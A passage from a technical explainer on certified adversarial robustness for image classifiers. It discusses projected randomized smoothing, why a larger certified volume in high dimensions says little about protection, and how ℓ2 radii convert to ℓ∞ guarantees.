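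If the second part of the network returns feature vectors of length at most one, their average over the noise has Lipschitz constant 0.80L/σ. The guarantee again covers changes to the input only if L is known.

### Projecting onto a data subspace

An encoder with a known constant can be as simple as a projection. Suppose the images in a dataset lie close to a flat subspace with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. The system projects each input onto this subspace, adds noise there and classifies the result. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi proposed such a method, projected randomized smoothing, in 2023. Xia and colleagues describe its benefit as a larger proven lower bound on the volume of the certified region.

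The volume grows because changes at right angles to the subspace don't affect the system's output. If R is the certified radius inside the subspace, any perturbation is safe as long as its projection onto the subspace is shorter than R. For example, with k = 500 on CIFAR-10, projection shortens a perturbation in a random direction to about 40% of its length, so the guarantee typically extends to 2.5R in that direction.

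The certified ℓ2 radius is still R, because an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely in the subspace. Projection alone doesn't raise R either. Adding noise to the full image and then projecting the result produces the same noise in the subspace, so ordinary smoothing has the same p_A if its base model starts with the projection. An improvement in R would have to come from a classifier that is easier to train on projected images.

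The volume of a certified region is a poor guide to protection in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so extending a region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion. A region can therefore have a far larger volume even though the most dangerous attacks need to be only slightly longer to escape it.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the benefit depends on the subspace. If the subspace contains only one colour value, the ℓ∞ radius equals R, so knowing which values the model ignores removes the factor of √d from the norm conversion. But images differ in overall brightness, so a subspace that fits them well will usually contain a direction close to uniform brightening. A change of t in every colour value then keeps almost its full length of t√d after projection, so the ℓ∞ radius is still about R/√d.

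Projection works equally well before a feature extractor. The averaged feature vector moves by at most 0.80/σ times the length of the projected perturbation. As with the output clusters, the system must use the same subspace for every input. Projection removes any detail outside the subspace, which could include small differences between similar classes.
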